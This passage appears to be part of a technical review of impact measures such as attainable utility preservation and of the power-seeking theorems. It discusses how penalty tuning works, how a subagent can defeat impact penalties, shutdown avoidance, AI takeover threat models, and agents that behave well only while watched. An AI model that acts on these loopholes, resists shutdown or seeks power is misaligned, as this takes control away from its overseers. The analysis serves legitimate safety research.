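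Another option is to track a very long list of facts about the world instead of the agent's abilities. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong showed that a subagent defeats this measure too under stepwise inaction. The measure does work when the baseline is inaction since the start, because anything the subagent changes still counts. But that combination gives up attainable utility altogether and brings back the problem of the vase on the conveyor belt. No later proposal seems to have closed the subagent loophole for AUP itself.

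### How much impact to allow

Even with a sound measure, designers would have to choose $\lambda$. Turner approached this by looking at whole plans. The agent picks the plan that maximizes

$$\text{utility} - \frac{\text{impact}}{R}$$

where $R$ is a number that sets how much impact the agent may cause (it isn't the reward function $R$). It does the job of $1/\lambda$, so a small $R$ makes the agent cautious. Designers start with a small $R$ and raise it slowly until the agent does something useful.

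Turner illustrated this with odd jobs, where money is the utility and time is the impact. Mowing a lawn pays $20 and takes one hour, a newspaper route pays $45 and takes four hours, and tending a garden pays $15 and takes one hour. Mowing is worth $20 - 1/R$ and the newspaper route $45 - 4/R$. These are equal when $R$ is 3/25 of an hour per dollar, so below that you mow and above it you deliver newspapers. You never tend the garden, because mowing pays more for the same time.

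The newspaper route pays $11.25 an hour, but you would switch to it from mowing only if you valued an hour at less than $8.33, because the three extra hours earn only $25 more. If you value an hour at $10, mowing leaves you $10 better off and the newspapers only $5. Turner proved the general result that, as $R$ rises, each new plan the agent switches to offers less extra utility per unit of extra impact than the one before.

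Designers need to know that a reasonable plan will come up well before a catastrophic one. Suppose doing nothing has a utility of 0 and no impact, and the highest-utility plan has a utility of 1. Suppose also that reasonable plans have a utility between 0.5 and 0.8 and an impact of at most 1, while every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10.

When $R$ reaches 3.33, the best reasonable plan is worth at least $0.8 - 1/3.33 = 0.5$. That beats every plan scoring below 0.5, so the agent no longer chooses a useless plan. A catastrophe is worth at most $1 - 10/R$, which is no better than doing nothing until $R$ reaches 10. So a reasonable plan is sure to appear by the time $R$ reaches 3.33, and catastrophes can't appear until $R$ is three times that. The factor of three is the impact ratio, 10, multiplied by the difference in utility between the best and worst reasonable plans, 0.3. Because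 this factor is greater than two, designers who start low enough and double $R$ each time can't skip over the safe range.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that the impact ratio holds for every catastrophe, including ones nobody has thought of. A takeover by subagent could have a measured impact near zero, so the agent might choose it even at the lowest settings. Equation 5 has a different problem. Shah found that it can penalize a mild step as heavily as a drastic one.

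The difference of 0.3 is also hard to guarantee, because scores are scaled so that the best possible plan gets 1, even if that plan is catastrophic. Suppose a paperclip maker can make ten paperclips a day by ordinary work or ten million by taking over. The takeover scores 1 and the ordinary plan scores 0.000001. Even if the takeover has ten times the impact of the ordinary plan, it beats doing nothing once $R$ passes 10, while the ordinary plan doesn't until $R$ passes a million. Designers could prevent this by giving no credit for paperclips after the tenth, but they would have to know that they needed to.

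The guarantee is also relative, so it doesn't help if the first $R$ is too high. Turner left this problem as an exercise for readers, and suggested starting $R$ at the impact of making a single paperclip and increasing it by that amount each time.

Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein worried that designers might spend a million steps in the range where the agent does nothing, then jump over the safe range into the dangerous one. Turner's theorem rules this out only if its premises hold. Naiff and Goel call the tuning problem open even for a correct impact measure, partly because the agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers don't, so the designers could raise $R$ past the safe range without noticing. Turner also worried that competition would push developers to weaken the penalty, and he proved that once $R$ is high enough, the agent simply maximizes its utility.

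Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also say that AUP has no principled way to choose $\lambda$. Their method, which uses a related penalty, raises $\lambda$ after a bad outcome and lowers it after a good one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. This suits mistakes that people can notice and recover from, but not a one-time catastrophe, because $\lambda$ would be raised only after it had happened.

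### Ranking safety above the task

Another approach is to stop trading impact against reward. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) aims to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it stays open to correction and shutdown, by giving it five separate scores. In order of priority, these reward the agent for waiting for human approval, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task.

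The impact score is a version of AUP for an agent that can't see everything. The agent works out how likely each possible state of the world is, then predicts the average value of several auxiliary scores if it acts and if it does nothing for one step. It is penalized for the difference between the two predictions.

Nayebi adds the five scores together, but gives the safety scores such large weights that no task reward can outweigh them. For example, if task utility always lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible impact violation is 0.1, the weight on impact has to be more than 20 times the weight on the task. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty, and pursues the task only within those limits. Another theorem covers many rounds and allows for errors in learning and planning.

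These results assume that the off-switch works and that task utility has a known limit. For people to benefit overall, they also have to switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to do more harm than shutdown. The framework uses stepwise inaction as its baseline, so it has the same problem with moving cars. To handle subagents, it assumes that every agent the system creates inherits the same five scores. Nayebi proves that without such a restriction, no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it will ever behave catastrophically.

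The theorem for many rounds applies only to agents that give the future very little weight. It requires each safety margin to be larger than a quantity that grows with the discount factor $\gamma$. The margin for impact is at most the impact weight $\alpha_4$, while that quantity is more than $8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because three other weights are larger than $\alpha_4$. So $\gamma$ must be below 1/9, which means the agent values reward at the next step less than one ninth as much as reward now. The bound on failure also grows quickly with time. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it multiplies the effect of any error by about 1.1 billion after ten rounds.

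A strict ranking also has a practical drawback, because avoiding even a tiny measured impact takes priority over the whole task. Nayebi suggests ignoring impacts below some threshold, but designers would then have to choose the threshold, which is much like choosing $\lambda$. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also puts a safety limit ahead of the agent's own objective, but it limits harm to the people the agent looks after, whereas AUP protects the agent's own options.

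## Whether power-seeking explains catastrophe, and what the theorems prove

A penalty on power can only prevent catastrophes that come from power-seeking. According to the catastrophic convergence conjecture, most catastrophes do. If the conjecture is wrong, even a penalty with no loopholes would leave people exposed to catastrophes that have other causes.

### The conjecture

Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want, and he calls a goal aligned if the best policies for pursuing it do what people want. He conjectures that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because of power-seeking. The conjecture covers only a single smart agent that acts optimally in the real world, or in another complex world that it shares with others, so a perfect tic-tac-toe program that never seizes power is not a counterexample.

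Turner derived the conjecture from two claims. The first is that people's long-term prospects remain reasonably good as long as they control the future, because with energy, resources, time and competence they can build something better. The second is that, realistically, an agent has a reason to take control from people only if doing so gives it power to pursue its own goal.

It is hard to defend both of these claims with the same meaning of "control". After a nuclear war, the survivors might have no rival and still have terrible prospects, which would contradict the first claim. If losing farms and factories also counts as losing control, the first claim is easier to defend. But then an agent can destroy people's control without gaining any for itself, which makes the second claim harder to defend.

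AUP-conceptual relies on reading the conjecture backwards, to mean that unaligned goals would not tend to lead to catastrophe without the incentive to gain power. A commenter used an analogy to show that this doesn't follow. People teleported to the moon tend to die because of a lack of oxygen, but they wouldn't necessarily live if they had oxygen. Similarly, suppose that 90 of 100 unaligned goals lead to catastrophe, 80 of them through power-seeking. The conjecture is then true, but removing the incentive to gain power leaves at least ten catastrophes. It may leave more, because an agent that gives up its preferred plan might switch to another harmful one.

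The commenter suggested a stricter wording, that if the optimal policy for a non-evil goal is catastrophic, it is catastrophic because of power-seeking. This is closer to what AUP needs, provided that "because" means the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without power-seeking. It is also much easier to refute, since one non-evil goal whose optimal policy is catastrophic for another reason would disprove it.

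### The virus laboratory

Krakovna doubted the conjecture because pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change don't require anyone to take over the world, and a superintelligent AI could cause one of them fairly easily without taking over. Krakovna's example is an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape, killing most or all life on the planet. Agent-reward AUP penalizes this AI for reading biology textbooks, but not for causing the pandemic if the pandemic doesn't help it design viruses.

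Turner himself had described a similar case, in which an AI mismanages the power grid and triggers a nuclear war, and he accepted that such things could happen. His claim was about selection pressure, or what makes a catastrophic policy the best one for a goal. He thought this was usually the power the policy brings.

Whether that answers Krakovna depends on why the virus escapes. If the AI needs its human technicians, their deaths cost it reward. An optimal AI would prevent the escape, so the accident is a mistake and the conjecture doesn't cover it. (Real AIs make mistakes, so a safeguard still has to deal with them.)

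But suppose the laboratory runs itself, and sealing the airlock takes one step. That delays all the later viruses by a step, which reduces the AI's reward by a tenth if $\gamma = 0.9$. The best policy is now to leave the airlock open, because that saves time. Turner could reply that the pandemic also increases the AI's power, since dead people can't switch it off, but the AI would have left the airlock open even if nobody could ever have switched it off. This optimal policy therefore causes a catastrophe without any incentive to seek power. A few such cases wouldn't refute the conjecture, but nobody has shown how common they are.

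### Power among several agents

To test the conjecture, researchers would need a world that contains an AI and people, or stand-ins for them. They would choose a range of goals for the AI, find its best policy for each, and measure how much the people can still achieve. They would then repeat the test with the benefits of power removed and see which catastrophes disappear. The published work covers parts of this test.

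Jacob Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, extended the measurement of power to games with several players. A player's power is the most that player could earn if everyone else kept their current strategies, averaged over the player's possible reward functions. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. Against someone who always plays rock, you can earn 1 by playing paper. If your opponent learns to play at random, the most you can expect falls to 1/2, so your opponent has reduced your power by playing better.

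Stavrianos proved that power is scarce in constant-sum games, where one side's gain is always another's loss. A commenter found this fairly obvious. People and an AI aren't in such a game, since both can gain from a new medicine or lose from a war. For games where the players' interests only partly conflict, the follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, contains only a hypothesis that scarcity depends on how well their goals align.

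Experiments support part of that hypothesis. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) completed a three-part series that applied Turner's measure to pairs of simulated agents. On average, agents with unrelated final goals competed over useful intermediate positions. Harris called this direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give agents the same intermediate aims. In a comment, he said that the version with a human and an AI was a useful model of the long run but not of the transition to it. These results make it more plausible that people lose when an AI gains, but the loss need not be catastrophic, because competition can leave the loser only a little worse off rather than ruined.

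In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) measured how much one agent could reduce another's reward by turning hostile for a single step, which is closer to what people fear. In one of their games, two players earn 3 each by trusting each other, but either can reduce the other's reward to 0. A player can also choose a safe move that guarantees 2. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of the other player's power, trust is worth $3 - 3\lambda$, so the safe move is better once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3.

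This measure applies directly to the potential victim, but it requires designers to know what the victim wants, which AUP was supposed to avoid. It also wrongly assigns an agent no power over you if everything the agent can do leaves you 10 units worse off, because the agent has no worse option to switch to.

### What the 2021 theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which NeurIPS accepted in 2021, gave power a formula for a single agent:

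$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. The formula averages the agent's attainable utility over $\mathcal{D}$. It subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and the fraction in front keeps the result bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

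Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is permanently off stays in one state, whose reward averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. A robot that can step into any of three states and remain there will pick the one with the highest reward, which averages 3/4, so its power is 3/4.

The ranking can reverse with a different $\mathcal{D}$. If the only reward is for being off, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore counted reward functions instead of choosing one distribution. Suppose staying on lets an agent choose among three end states, shutdown leads to a fourth, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. Shutdown is optimal in the six where it gets the 4, and staying on is optimal in the other 18, or three quarters. The same holds for any four distinct numbers.

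The 2021 theorem is more general but gives a weaker bound on the fraction, at least half. The larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping the labels of some states turns the shutdown option into one of the others. If the agent discounts future reward, the states behind each option must also be reachable only by choosing that option now. If the agent cares only about long-run average reward, the theorem compares the patterns of states that the agent could keep visiting forever. The patterns being compared must share no states with any pattern outside the comparison that could be best for some reward function.

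Ofer, the commenter behind the subagent objection, argued that these conditions fail more often than readers would realize. They can fail when the agent can move in cycles, and they do fail when it can reverse its action. For example, a robot in a corridor with two open doors can go left, come back and go right. The theorem doesn't apply to its first choice because it can reach the right-hand room even if it goes left first. Ofer also complained that readers had to absorb about 20 definitions to see what the theorems proved.

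He added that the theorems generally don't apply to environments with chance events. Turner and colleagues say the theorems do apply, but concede that irregular randomness can break the symmetry. If a robot has even a tiny chance of breaking down permanently at each step, whatever it does, all its plans end in the same broken state. The long-run version of the theorems then can't be used to distinguish between those plans, because it only considers where the robot ends up.

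The theorem applies most clearly to shutdown, because an agent can't undo it. It applies less clearly to gathering money and materials, which is gradual and often reversible. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and wrote that they didn't yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power from other agents. The theorem therefore supports one step towards the catastrophic convergence conjecture, but doesn't show that people lose anything.

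### Agents that aren't optimal

The sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), replaces optimality with retargetability. A decision procedure has parameters, such as a utility function, which scores outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its parameters can redirect it from the first set to the second. If every parameter setting that favors the first set has $n$ rearrangements that favor the second, and all these rearranged settings are distinct, then at least $n$ times as many settings favor the second set as favor the first.

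Their simplest example has Pac-Man facing a ghost on one side and a cherry and an apple on the other. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. An agent that maximizes utility chooses the ghost in two of them and survives in the other four. The tendency to survive remains in a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, which survives half the time in four of the arrangements and always in the other two.

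The result also covers agents that minimize utility, agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability, and any other procedure that depends only on expected utility. It covers picking a final outcome at random, but not pressing buttons at random, because Pac-Man would soon be eaten. It doesn't cover a procedure that always chooses the ghost, because that procedure isn't retargetable. Turner also excluded imitation learning, because an imitator has a built-in bias towards what it has seen.

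Utilities can now apply to what an agent observes, so the agent no longer has to see the whole state of the world. But Turner and Tadepalli didn't see how to apply their theorem to partially observable worlds with infinitely many states.

They illustrated the case of trained agents with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from many rooms. The agent is rewarded at the end for the items it holds, and each item has its own fixed value. Suppose a learning algorithm can explore the first room, which has a key, and three more, one of which has a sword. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values makes the agent leave to get the sword, so at least as many choices of item values make it leave as make it stay.

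This argument assumes that training finds the sword and produces an agent that pursues whatever earned more reward. DQN, which never leaves the first room, isn't retargetable in this way. Turner and Tadepalli reasoned about these algorithms but didn't train any agents to check. They expected better algorithms to be more retargetable, because a useful algorithm can learn many tasks. They also suggested that different rewards would give advanced agents different internal goals, but labelled this as speculation.

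In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered only goals that fit an agent's behavior in training. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behavior. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose a trained agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it can accept or avoid shutdown. The training data don't constrain the rewards of states the agent has never visited, so those rewards can be swapped without conflicting with the data. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes avoiding shutdown better, because the agent collects the larger reward repeatedly. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals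 favor avoiding shutdown, which is 90 percent when $n$ is nine.

The proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that training picks this goal at random from all those consistent with training, and that no state from training is reachable from the new situation. Under the last two assumptions, training has no influence on how the agent values the new states. This is a strong assumption, because developers train agents hoping that what the agents learn will carry over.

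### What the counting leaves out

The reasoning in the 2021 paper also implies that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase right away, since that removes options. The robot in the earlier example breaks it because its reward isn't one of the many that favor an intact vase. To predict what a real agent will do, we need to know which goals training produces, and the theorems don't address this.

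Turner later made the point with a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers elsewhere, so someone counting functions would expect training to fail, yet it finds a function that works on new sums. "I'm kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments," he wrote, referring to his two papers. Hubinger agreed that counting functions was invalid, but said his own arguments for deceptive AI had counted the settings of a network's parameters. That count would be more relevant, since many settings can produce the same function, but Turner doubted that anyone understood networks well enough to do it.

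Thorstad (2026) makes a similar objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, developing a case from the working paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. One could swap those numbers, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

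In his second objection, Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large group of harmless states that an agent can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the outside world offers three. If we assign 12 distinct rewards to these states in every possible way, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three quarters of the assignments, so the same counting argument implies that most agents would go there voluntarily. Either there is an easy way to make agents harmless, or the result depends on how finely we divide the world into states.

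The best reply is to count only plausible rewards, which Turner and Tadepalli's theorem allows. If rewards depend on features such as the items an agent holds, all the sheep-counting states are worth the same and the trick fails. But this reply requires finding out which features trained agents care about.

Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown is very different from wanting to disempower humanity. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. He adds that when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused for the right moral reasons. GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about what an agent with tools would do during a long task.

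If Thorstad is right, catastrophe is less likely than many people think, but the conjecture could still be true because it concerns what causes the catastrophes that do occur. His argument counts more strongly against Turner's separate claim that trained agents will generally try to take over.

That claim has support that doesn't depend on counting. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent that wants power for its own ends would behave well while people are watching, because it expects them to penalize bad behavior. Good behavior earns a high reward, which reinforces the goals that produced it. Training might therefore favor power-seeking goals, but the argument assumes that an agent with broad misaligned goals appears in the first place.

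In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney accepts that power is useful for many goals but doubts how much this helps predict behavior, because an agent's options often can't be clearly ranked by how much power they offer. He expects the idea to predict more about agents with a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. The conjecture is meant to cover those agents, so this limit weakens the conjecture less than it weakens predictions about everyday behavior.

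### Turner's later view

Turner later warned against treating a reward function as the agent's goal, based on a different view of training in which reward controls how strongly each experience changes a network. If a robot gets a reward for reaching a door, training strengthens whatever computations took it there, perhaps ones that make it follow walls. The robot needn't represent the reward at all, let alone find the policy that maximizes it. On this view, theorems and conjectures about optimal policies reveal little about trained agents.

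In October 2024, Turner wrote that he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis but sometimes fantasized about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* because it might mislead people about what reinforcement learning produces. He had said earlier that the mistake cost him thousands of hours. He thinks better of the 2022 paper, which he says has a chance of applying to realistic agents.

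Retargetability may well apply to agents built on language models, because a user can redirect one by changing its instructions. Turner still worries about people who give such agents large-scale projects. But people don't choose instructions by shuffling outcomes at random, so the fraction of instructions that favor gaining power may be very different among those people actually give than among all possible instructions.
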